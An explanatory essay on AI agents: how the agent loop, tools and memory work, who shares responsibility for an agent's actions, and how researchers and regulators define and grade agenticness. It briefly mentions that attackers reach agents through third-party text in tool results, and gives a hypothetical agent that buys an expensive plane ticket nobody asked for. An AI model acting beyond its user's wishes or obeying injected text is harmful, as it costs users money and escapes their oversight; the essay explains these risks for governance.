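# Agentic AI as a substitute for human action

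## What an AI agent is and how it acts

An AI agent is a system, built around an AI model, that chooses and takes a series of actions to pursue a given goal. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces text, like the one behind ChatGPT. A person states a goal, such as fixing a piece of software or scheduling a week of meetings, and the system works out the steps and carries them out through other software. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes such a system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. Agents can now do jobs that used to need a person at every step. According to NIST, they can work for hours on their own, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop for goods.

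### One task, three ways

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a literature review to show what it means for a system to be more agentic. A person using a search engine types the queries, clicks through to related works, reads the papers, looks through their bibliographies, copies what matters into a document and edits the text. The search engine only matches queries to pages.

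Chan and colleagues move directly from there to a more agentic system, but a plain chatbot is a useful intermediate case. Given the subject, a chatbot without web access writes a few paragraphs of finished prose, so the person no longer has to take notes or write a first draft. Nobody has searched for papers, however, because the model wrote the draft from what it learned in training. Much of the old work therefore returns as checking, since a careful person still has to look up each paper the draft names, confirm that it exists, read it, and find anything published since the model was trained.

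Given only a topic, an agent can run the searches, open the results, follow up references and write a literature review, and the person sees the finished product. Chan and colleagues note that WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that let a language model browse the web, could already do this to some extent. They add that the user no longer needs to specify which papers are relevant, and no longer can. Choosing the papers was a chore, but it was also how the user's judgement shaped the review.

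### The loop

An agent does all this by repeating one short cycle. Bolin (2026), who works at OpenAI, describes the cycle for the company's coding agent, Codex, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The program around the model, which engineers call the scaffold or harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, some facts about the surroundings such as the current folder, and the user's request. The scaffold sends this prompt to the model, which produces either a message for the user or a request to run a particular tool. If the output is a tool request, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request.

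In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model first outputs a request for a command that prints the file, which changes nothing on the disk. The scaffold, an ordinary program, runs the command and adds the file's text to the prompt, so the model's next output can take account of what the file contains. The model only produces text that names a command and never touches the file itself.

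The usual stopping rule therefore depends on the model's own output. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that a turn ends when Claude, the company's model, judges that it has finished the task or needs more context. This is a fairly weak guarantee that the work is done well, since a closing message such as "I added the diagram" ends the turn whether or not the diagram is any good. For a firmer stop, the user can interrupt, and Anthropic lets developers who build on its loop set limits on cost.

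Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* has a longer trace, for a coding agent whose whole instruction is to fix the failing tests. (Tests, here, are small programs that check whether the software behaves as its authors intended.) The agent might go through six steps:

| Step | What the agent does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests to see which fail | Reads |
| 2 | Reads the error output | Reads |
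| 3 | Searches for the source files involved | Reads |
| 4 | Reads those files | Reads |
| 5 | Edits the files | Changes the project |
| 6 | Runs the tests again | Reads |

Only step 5 is meant to change anything, but the tests run in steps 1 and 6 are also code, and badly written ones can leave files behind or write to a database. The person's instruction specified an end state, not the six steps, and left the cause, location and repair open. The sequence can also change. If the tests still fail at step 6, the new error output goes into the prompt and the model can try a different repair.

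Some changes are easier to undo than others. Claude Code copies a file before editing it, so the user can reverse a bad edit. It doesn't copy remote databases or live websites, so Anthropic directs users to control changes to those with permissions, which apply before the agent acts.

### Tools, memory and scaffold

A tool is any software function the model can call to read from or change the world outside it. The model is given a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. Codex's shell tool takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. A shell is the program through which people type commands to a computer, so this one tool lets the model do many different things. Claude Code can likewise run any command that its user could. Other tools are much narrower, such as the Codex tool that only updates the model's own plan for the task. Users can also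 attach tools from outside suppliers. Bolin notes that the sandbox, which restricts what a command can reach, covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, so the outside tools have to enforce their own limits.

An agent's memory is mostly its prompt. Each request to the model carries the whole conversation, including earlier tool calls and their results, so a model at step 6 can use what it found at step 2. If every step adds about the same amount of text *k*, then request number *n* carries *nk*, and the total over *n* requests is *kn*(*n*+1)/2. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the total text sent, and Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth. If the model reuses its earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt, its total computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation, and Codex's engineers work to keep that beginning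 unchanged.

An agent is also limited by its context window, the most text a model can handle in one call. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a turn and reach this limit. The scaffold then compacts the conversation, replacing it with a much shorter version. Claude Code uses a summary, and Anthropic warns that it may omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A rule that the user typed once at the start can therefore be lost halfway through a long job. Users can prevent this by writing lasting rules in a file that the scaffold loads every time. Files also carry information between sessions, which would otherwise start with none. Claude Code keeps its own notes and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever limit comes first, at the start of the next session.

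Without tools, the same model is a chatbot. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude can then only respond with text. The user does the scaffold's job, copying the suggested command into a terminal, running it, pasting the error message back and asking what to try next. The loop is the same, except that a person at least glances at each command before it runs. When a scaffold runs the commands, that check disappears unless someone builds it back in. Claude Code offers several settings for this. In manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs shell commands, while in automatic mode a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones.

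So whether something is an agent depends on the whole system, not just the model. The model still matters, because running a weak model in a loop mostly accumulates errors. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines agenticness as the degree to which a system can pursue complex goals in complex environments, adaptably and with little supervision. It distinguishes this from performance, but says better performance may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent in some contexts.

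### Delegation and the parties around an agent

Giving an agent a goal without specifying the steps is delegation, which economists studied long before anyone delegated to software. In principal-agent theory, an agent does work on behalf of a principal, which can be a person or an organisation. The two have different information and incentives, and the principal does not tell the agent how to do the job. Chan and colleagues treat humans as the principals and algorithmic systems as the agents.

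The part about information applies easily to AI agents. The agent doing the literature review goes through papers its user has never opened, and the user can't tell from the finished text what the agent left out. The part about incentives is harder to apply, because a human agent has a salary and a career to think of, and it is much less clear what would correspond to these in software. Chan and colleagues nonetheless hold that it is coherent to talk about a system's incentives.

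Delegation to software also involves more people than the two in the theory. Shavit and colleagues first describe a user who asks a personal assistant for help baking a good chocolate cake that night. The assistant works out the ingredients, finds sellers and has everything delivered with a printed recipe. They then imagine a failure, in which a user who does not live in Japan asks for supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

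Four parties could have prevented the purchase. The *model developer*, which trains the underlying model, could have made it more reliable at following what users want. The *system deployer*, which builds and runs the product around the model and connects it to tools, could have required approval before any action. The *user*, who starts the agent and gives it the goal, could have refused to let a system known for mistakes make purchases. The airline, a *third party* that dealt with the agent, could have required a human's consent before selling the ticket. Each can therefore blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person, company or other legal entity, but not the AI system itself, to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes.

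In real products, these roles can overlap. In the white paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI develops the model and runs the infrastructure that connects it to tools, while a separate company writes the app, its instructions and its email template. OpenAI is then the model developer and shares the role of deployer with the app company. The customer who asks for a meeting is the user, and the people who receive the invitations are third parties who may not know that software wrote to them.

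This arrangement is partly visible in the prompt, where each item has a role. Bolin lists the roles, from most weight to least, as system, developer, user and assistant. Codex puts its sandbox rules under the developer role, one rank above the user's request. Third-party text enters through tool results when the agent opens a web page or reads an email, and attackers commonly reach agents this way.

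### How the word narrowed

In AI research the word "agent" is decades older than language models, and it used to cover far more. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, first appeared in 1995. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Lecture slides based on the book, by Russell, Norvig and Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, write this as a function

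*f* : *P*\* → *A*

where *P*\* is the set of possible histories of everything perceived so far and *A* is the set of available actions. The slides list thermostats as agents, next to humans and robots. A thermostat does sense the temperature and switch the heating, so it qualifies. So would a pocket calculator, if one cares to view the display of "4" as an action, though the chapter adds that this would hardly help anyone to understand calculators. Russell and Norvig meant the notion as a tool for analysing systems and did not claim that it sorts the world into agents and everything else. Today's coding agents fit the formula quite well, with the growing prompt as the history and the next tool call as the action.

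Franklin and Graesser (1996) did want a dividing line. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, they reviewed the existing definitions and objected that Russell and Norvig's, read loosely, covers every program, since every program takes input and produces output. They proposed that an autonomous agent is a system within an environment that senses and acts on that environment over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify, because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then sits idle until someone calls it again. The thermostat still qualifies, which they accepted. The coding agent above meets their feedback condition, since its edit at step 5 changes the test results at step 6. A chatbot is harder to classify, because it stops after each answer, much as the payroll program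 stops after each run, but its answers affect what the user types next.

Franklin and Graesser also noticed that "agent" has two everyday meanings, one who acts and one who acts in place of another with permission. They built their definition on the first, reasoning that the second presupposes it. Since about 2023, people who build software on language models have slowly moved towards a much narrower technical use. The programmer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions from Twitter users and, with a language model's help, sorted them into 13 groups. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He decided against adding that a user sets the goal, because in some products one model sets goals for another.

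Willison's least favorite definition of agents is as replacements for human staff, an idea he dismissed as science fiction in September 2025. His main reason was that software can't take responsibility for a mistake as an employee can. Agents have become much more capable since then, but this objection has little to do with capability. It applies to handing over a job together with the responsibility for it, and leaves open how many of the job's tasks an agent could do while a person remains responsible for the result.

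Companies that sell agents often prefer a looser definition. In October 2025, Willison recorded OpenAI's definition of an agent as a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user. This is close to Franklin and Graesser's second meaning, with "independently" added. Independence alone is a poor test of agency. Many factory robots run for long stretches with no operator, and Chan and colleagues call them highly autonomous but say they lack agency, because they work strictly within the factory and affect only the product in front of them.

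## Measuring how agentic a system is

If independence alone doesn't make a system agentic, comparing systems requires deciding what else counts. Many researchers now treat agency as a matter of degree and split it into several properties, so they can call one system more agentic than another without deciding how agentic a system must be to count as an agent. Four such accounts, published between 2023 and 2025, share much of their vocabulary but measure somewhat different things.

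### Four sets of properties

Shavit and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no clear line separated agents from the AI systems of the time, such as GPT-4. They split agenticness into four components and compared two systems on each.

- *Goal complexity* is how hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that answers questions about both programming and law has more of it than one that only sorts the same questions into the two subjects.
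- *Environmental complexity* grows with the number of domains, stakeholders and outside tools, and with the length of time involved. A program that plays any board game expertly has more of it than a program that only plays chess.
- *Adaptability* is how well the system reacts to unexpected circumstances. Human customer-service staff have more of it than an automated service that follows fixed rules.
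- *Independent execution* is how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with little human intervention or supervision. A car that drives itself under certain conditions has more of it than a car that a person has to drive throughout.

Chan and colleagues wanted to anticipate harms, and they chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They list four characteristics that make a system more agentic. *Underspecification* is the degree to which it can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so. *Directness of impact* is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which it acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Other researchers have tried to develop formal tests for this. *Long-term planning* covers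 making decisions that depend on one another over time and making predictions far into the future. None of these characteristics requires a language model or tools. On this account, a recommendation algorithm becomes more agentic if it learns to shift its users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) groups the factors that make a system more agentic under existing definitions into three clusters, without offering a new definition. *Environment and goals* covers complex environments and complex goals that the system pursues without being told how. *User interface and supervision* covers taking instructions in natural language and needing less supervision from the user. *System design* covers tool use, planning, and whether a language model decides what the program does next.

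Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science and identify four properties. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without external direction or control, and *efficacy* is the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment. *Goal complexity* is the ability to form or pursue more complex goals, and *generality* is the range of roles and tasks in which a system works well. They acknowledge that not every definition mentions generality.

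The table sets the components side by side.

| Property | Shavit and colleagues | Chan and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without a person | Independent execution | Directness of impact | Part of interface and supervision | Autonomy |
| Long, dependent sequences of steps | Part of environmental complexity | Long-term planning | Part of environment and goals | Part of goal complexity |
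| Difficulty of the goal | Goal complexity | No counterpart | Part of environment and goals | Goal complexity |
| Freedom to choose the method | In the definition, but not a component | Underspecification | Part of environment and goals | Part of autonomy |
| Coping with complicated or changing surroundings | Environmental complexity and adaptability | No counterpart | Part of environment and goals | Part of goal complexity |
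| Breadth of tasks | Part of goal and environmental complexity | No counterpart | Part of environment and goals | Generality |
| Size of the effect on the world | No counterpart | No counterpart | No counterpart | Efficacy |
| Behaving as if in pursuit of an objective | Assumed | Goal-directedness | No counterpart | Only as a minimum |
| How the system is built | No counterpart | No counterpart | System design | No counterpart |

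Even the rows with four entries are only rough matches. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) pairs independent execution with directness of impact, but the two differed for the assistant that bought a plane ticket to Japan when its user wanted cake supplies. Its impact was as direct as possible, since no person stood between it and the airline. Its independent execution was poor, because that component requires the system to achieve its goal.

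Only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade how much an action matters. Shavit and colleagues note that physical consequences raise the risks and opportunities of independent execution, but they leave physicality out of their definition.

Unlike the other clusters, the system-design cluster concerns how a system is built, not how it behaves, and Kapoor and colleagues' own experiments give reason for caution about it. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to compare several elaborate agents with a simple baseline. The elaborate agents debugged their code, reflected on errors or explored alternative solutions. The baseline ran the same model again, up to five times, with a little more randomness each time. The best elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than the baseline, and one of the elaborate agents cost more than 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues allow that such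 techniques may help on harder problems, but a list of design features is still fairly weak evidence of what a system can do.

### The scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel went further than the others and gave each property levels from 0 to 5. They adapted the autonomy scale from the one that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars. Three of the scales work in the same way:

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
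|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal, so is not an agent | Can do no task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, with no transfer even to close relatives |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence | Masters a family of related tasks, such as board games |
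| 3 | Does most tasks; the principal contributes to critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the others | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some hard in themselves | Works across most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Also generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | Does all human cognitive tasks |

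Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy, the highest level, undesirable unless the system is aligned, its capabilities are limited and its effects stay wholly contained.

Goal complexity is the hardest of these to pin down. Most people would agree that turning off a light switch is simpler than setting the right interest rate for a national economy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that goals become more complex with more steps, more choices at each step, subgoals that have to come in a certain order, constraints, and competing objectives. A search drone, for example, has to cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards. One measure they suggest is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it. This seems a poor fit for some cases, since the rules for winning at Go are short but winning is very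 hard. They also suggest comparing the tasks a system completes with the length of the plans that people need for them, which looks more practical.

The efficacy scale combines two judgements. One is how much the system can change its environment, from observation only, through minor and intermediate impact, to near-complete control. The other is the kind of environment. A *simulated* environment has strict boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a *mediated* environment, the system affects the real world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a *physical* environment, it handles tangible objects directly, and nobody can simply reset the results. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the two in a matrix:

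| Environment | Observation only | Minor impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

The entries follow a simple rule, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't write it down. Number the impact levels *a* = 1, 2, 3 from minor to comprehensive, and the environments *b* = 0, 1, 2 from simulated to physical. Then

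*E* = *a* + *b*

for every system that can do more than observe. So one step up in impact counts exactly as much as one step towards the physical world, and complete control of a simulation ranks level with a minor effect on physical objects. There is no obvious reason why these should be equal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix as a heuristic and say that users may need to adjust the weights, or add dimensions such as speed and reversibility.

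The kinds of environment also don't cover actions that have no human intermediary and don't involve tangible objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser program that only recommends trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. The recommending program belongs in the mediated row, but the trading program fits none of the rows. Neither does most of what today's agents do directly, such as sending an email or deleting a database.

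For impact, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also mention a possible numerical measure called empowerment, an agent's capacity to influence its own future sensory inputs through its actions. They scale it from 0 to 1, with minor impact below 0.33 and comprehensive impact from 0.67 upwards. This is close to Franklin and Graesser's requirement that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. Empowerment wouldn't replace the distinction between environments, because a program could have great influence over its future inputs in a video game and none on anything people care about.

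### Profiles of particular systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the combination of a system's four levels its agentic profile. They give profiles for AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go-playing program), ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and a Waymo self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3: plays unaided, but people start games and handle faults | E.1: affects only a simulated game | GC.2: has one goal, reached through a complex sequence | G.1: plays only Go |
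| ChatGPT-3.5 | A.2: answers alone, but people start tasks and check outputs | E.2: affects the world through what users think and decide | GC.3: responds sensibly to many complicated requests | G.3: covers advice, translation and other domains |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3: runs long sequences without direct supervision | E.3: mostly mediated, with some direct computer operations | GC.4: coordinates several objectives | G.3: covers language, analysis and computer use |
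| Waymo car | A.4: drives without human control, but may ask for help in rare cases | E.4: has physical effects that are hard or impossible to reverse | GC.4: balances safety, speed and comfort | G.2: handles only driving and navigation |

Some of these scores are debatable. ChatGPT-3.5 is scored GC.3, which requires a system to break a complex goal into subgoals, yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it lacks the active reasoning to do this once goals become complex enough. They give AlphaGo a low score, E.1, because it can't act outside the rules of the game, but they also describe impact partly as control over outcomes, and AlphaGo had a great deal of control over who won.

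A more recent case is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The scores below are the author's own, not Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, and apply to the product in late 2026. They cover two set-ups that use the same model. In one, the agent runs in manual mode on a disposable copy of a project. In the other, it runs in automatic mode and has the passwords for a company's live website and database.

| Scale | Manual mode, disposable copy | Automatic mode, live website |
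|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.2: it asks before it edits files or runs shell commands, so the user has to stay engaged | A.3: it acts without asking unless a classifier blocks the action, but still returns to the user for missing context |
| Efficacy | E.2: it can make substantial changes, but only in a space the user can throw away | E.4: it can make substantial changes that persist and that the user may be unable to reverse |
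| Goal complexity | GC.4: it splits a job into many subgoals, orders them and revises the plan when a repair fails | GC.4: for the same reason |
| Generality | G.3: it can write code and prose and analyse data | G.3: for the same reason |

The E.4 is the least certain of these scores because the agent's environment falls between the mediated and physical rows. The physical row seems closer, since the changes are lasting and no person has to carry them out. Choosing the mediated row, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mostly did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would give an E.3. The agent falls short of GC.5 because that level requires a system to generate its own goals without limit, and here the user sets the overall goal. It does meet part of the GC.5 description, since it interprets vague requests like "fix the failing tests". A G.4 would need evidence from most human cognitive domains, but Kasirzadeh and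 Gabriel give neither a list of domains nor a pass mark, so that score would be hard to confirm or refute.

Switching the mode and giving the model some passwords changed two of the four levels, though the model itself stayed the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect such changes and call profiles dynamic. They think tools can raise efficacy, better reasoning can raise autonomy and goal complexity, and releasing a system to hundreds of millions of users raises its efficacy sharply. They see a case for reappraising agents regularly and for each deployment. A single profile for "Claude" would therefore be of little use.

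The levels are less sensitive to progress. Agents can now work for hours on their own, but the live set-up differs from the profile of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, by only one disputed level of efficacy. Both get GC.4, although the live set-up can handle much longer jobs. A measure based on how long the same tasks take people would separate them.

### Where the accounts come apart

Chan and colleagues deny the factory robot agency because it is confined to the factory and the product, but that reason doesn't match any of their four characteristics. A welding robot acts on the car body with no human in between, so its directness of impact is high. A more natural reason would have been that the robot is low on underspecification, since someone programmed every movement in advance.

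Shavit and colleagues would give the same robot credit for independent execution, because it reliably achieves its goal without supervision, and little credit for anything else. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales it would score about A.4, E.3, GC.1 and G.1, the same efficacy score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. Bent's example of the lowest level of agentic interaction with an environment is an arm that identifies parts and picks them up from predefined locations. So the robot has no agency, a little, or a lot of one component of it, depending on the framework. These researchers would probably agree on what the robot can do, and most of their disagreement is about how to summarise it.

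Shavit and colleagues' treatment of success raises a deeper difficulty. They define agenticness by what a system can "adaptably achieve", and include how reliably it does so under independent execution, yet they keep agenticness distinct from performance. This distinction works in some cases. A chess program can get much better at chess without becoming more agentic, because it doesn't take on harder kinds of goals or need less supervision. But if an agent's success rate on week-long projects falls from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, it can no longer reliably achieve those goals alone. By their definition it has become less agentic, though only its performance has changed. They have a similar problem with generality, which they also call distinct from agenticness even though their goal complexity includes how wide a range of goals a system can achieve.

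This difference matters when using the accounts to think about harm. Under Shavit and colleagues' definition, failure makes a system less agentic, so the assistant that bought the plane ticket was less agentic than one that found the cake supplies. Under Chan and colleagues' characteristics, both assistants acted equally directly and with as much left unspecified. The first assistant's failure didn't make it any safer. It makes sense to count success when judging what work an agent can take over, but the better question for judging what it might damage is what it can do without a person in between, whether or not it does it well.

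Adding up the levels in a profile is not a sound way to rank systems, because the levels are ordinal: they give an order but not a distance. The step from A.3 to A.4 need not be as large as the step from G.2 to G.3. With the current numbering, AlphaGo totals 7, ChatGPT-3.5 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools 13 and the Waymo car 14. Relabeling the generality levels 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 would keep their order, and so change no information, but it would raise Claude's total to 15 and put it ahead of the Waymo car, which would stay at 14.

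One way to compare systems without depending on the labels is to call one more agentic than another only if it is at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. By this rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is more agentic than both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car is more agentic than AlphaGo. The other three pairs can't be ranked. For instance, the Waymo car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality, so which of them is more agentic depends on the purpose of the comparison.

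Researchers can avoid the problem by varying one property at a time. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition and describes experiments that vary autonomy while holding efficacy, generality and goal complexity fixed. The paper uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably. This is reasonable within the experiment, but a reader who remembers only the headline could easily conclude that they are the same thing.

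### Whether the word needs a minimum

Bent thinks that measuring degrees of agency is not enough, because "agent" now covers systems with almost nothing in common. For example, two papers at one AI conference had agents in their titles. In one, several language models worked in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, software learned by trial and error to play games such as hide-and-seek. A test designed for one of these systems would reveal little about the other.

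Bent therefore sets three minimum requirements. An agent must make lasting, measurable changes to its environment. It must plan over several steps to pursue goals, and those goals must adapt to the environment. It must also keep some representation of the environment's state between interactions. Simple chatbots and programs that only classify their inputs don't meet these requirements. Systems that do are rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Shavit and colleagues do not treat temporal coherence, which concerns consistent operation over time through memory, as a separate component. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner meets the minimum requirements, and Bent rates it intermediate for temporal coherence, because it stores maps and its cleaning history,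 and for autonomy, because it can return to its charger when the battery runs low.

Whether a chatbot counts as agentic depends on the measure used. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2 or 3 on all four scales, and above AlphaGo on three of them. Under Bent's requirements, a vacuum cleaner is an agent but a simple chatbot is not.

People who treat agency as a matter of degree often still set a minimum. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that something with no goal, or with no influence on its environment, is not an agent. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) adopts Shavit and colleagues' four components but says that ChatGPT alone would not count as agentic. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, lists only those that satisfy all of its agency criteria. One criterion is the ability to pursue a high-level objective,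 such as "make money", by breaking it into subgoals.

They disagree on where the minimum should be. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a model by Bommarito and colleagues requires only a goal, perception and action, all of which a thermostat arguably has. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires five elements, including a standing intent and some appraisal of what is significant, but allows partial versions of them. Bent also applies the minimum inconsistently. Bent excludes static expert systems, which answer from a fixed store of rules, partly because they can't learn. But learning is not among the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner can't learn from experience either.

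Part of the problem is that the requirements are matters of degree. Bent wants changes that "meaningfully" alter the environment, so somebody has to decide how much change is meaningful. Bent accepts that a language model with tools could count as agentic or not, depending on how its developers set it up, and that the field still needs measurable standards. Bent responds to the objection that a strict definition might stifle research by arguing that the current vagueness hinders research more, and that researchers can choose to adopt the framework where they find it useful.

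Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, have since collected existing metrics for each of the five dimensions. One example, from research on navigation, is success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ · *ℓ*ᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, *ℓ*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of trials, *S*ᵢ is 1 if the system reaches the goal in trial *i* and 0 if it doesn't, *ℓ*ᵢ is the length of the shortest path and *p*ᵢ is the length of the path the system took. A robot that succeeds in one of two trials, by a route twice as long as necessary, scores 0.25. The Tool Dexterity Index gives +1 for each optimal use of a tool, −1 for each misuse and −0.5 for each time the system ignores a better tool, then divides the sum by the number of opportunities. An agent with seven optimal uses, one misuse and two better tools ignored scores 0.5. Both measures are precise, but they measure performance on particular tasks.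 Researchers who try to quantify agenticness tend to end up measuring performance, which Shavit and colleagues wanted to keep separate from agenticness.

Bent, like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, accepts both a minimum and a spectrum above it, so their dispute is narrower than it first looks. The remaining question is whether a single minimum can serve every purpose, and the disagreement about thermostats and chatbots suggests that it can't. A cut-off is easier to defend when it has a stated purpose. For example, a bank could require extra checks for any software that can move money without approval, and would not have to decide whether that software is an agent.

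### Official definitions and the cost of loose ones

Regulators have had to work without an agreed definition. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and cited one that found no clear legal definition of agentic AI as of the end of 2025. The only formal framework they found for agentic AI was Singapore's, released in January 2026. It describes agentic AI as systems that use AI agents to plan over multiple steps towards specified objectives. It notes that there is no consensus on what an "agent" is and lists only common features, such as some independent planning and action.

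The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tried to clarify the terms *AI agents* and *agentic AI* in a working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), by mapping the features in existing definitions onto its own definition of an AI system. According to a summary on the OECD's AI blog, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, AI agents perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy to achieve specific goals. Agentic AI generally refers to several co-ordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over longer periods with minimal supervision.

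This distinction conflicts with the graded accounts, in which "agentic" describes how much a system has of certain properties, regardless of the number of agents. In the OECD's terms, Claude Code running alone on a live website would be an AI agent but probably not agentic AI, while a set of small office assistants that pass tasks to one another might qualify. A rule for "agentic AI" could therefore miss a powerful single agent. NIST's description would include both, because it requires only one generative model and the software around it. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks, warns of intended or unintended safe harbours for the design decisions that determine whether an agentic system causes harm.

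Buyers have a related problem, because leading firms define agents differently. *Lost in Definition*, by Atalan, Reynolds and Jensen of the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares the firms' descriptions on seven features: autonomy, a language model, learning, memory, planning, collaboration and perception. Autonomy was the only feature that all the firms required, and they disagreed on what it meant. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey calls a customer-service chatbot a rudimentary version of an agent.

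CSIS, which is mainly concerned with defence, describes three problems with the loose use of "agent". Testers can't set a standard evaluation when vendors apply the word to everything from a simple script to an autonomous decision system. A procurement office that asks for "agentic capabilities" may receive little more than a chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than it realised, and either would satisfy the contract. Officials may also apply the wrong safety and legal reviews because they can't tell whether they have bought a decision aid or something closer to a member of staff. CSIS relies mostly on hypothetical cases, which show how such mistakes could happen but not how often they do. The OECD blog post makes the milder claim that governance needs precise concepts to be effective and well informed.

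Some evidence suggests that ordinary users are confused too. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, who found that participants were unsure what agents could do and sometimes misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent. Some hesitated to give an instruction because they couldn't predict how much the agent would do in response.

CSIS wants vendors to supply a capability sheet for each system, with agreed categories covering where the system sits in an organisation's work, what it can start without approval and who is responsible when it acts. The OECD post similarly suggests that policymakers could distinguish systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact, a list close to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. A buyer of Claude Code could learn from a capability sheet whether the agent will run in manual or automatic mode and which passwords it will hold,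 details that the word "agentic" doesn't convey.

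## Whether a system has goals of its own to pursue

The graded accounts of agency all refer to goals, and most assume that a system can have one. Chan and colleagues are more careful, and say only that a system acts *as if* it were built for one. It is not obvious when this description is justified. A user who tells a coding agent to fix the failing tests has plainly given it a goal. But a rock will also stay where it is after a person tells it to, so behavior that matches an instruction is not enough to justify the description.

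### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways that people predict what a thing will do. In the *physical stance*, they use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the *design stance*, they rely on what its designers built it to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. In the *intentional stance*, they treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do. Dennett held that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

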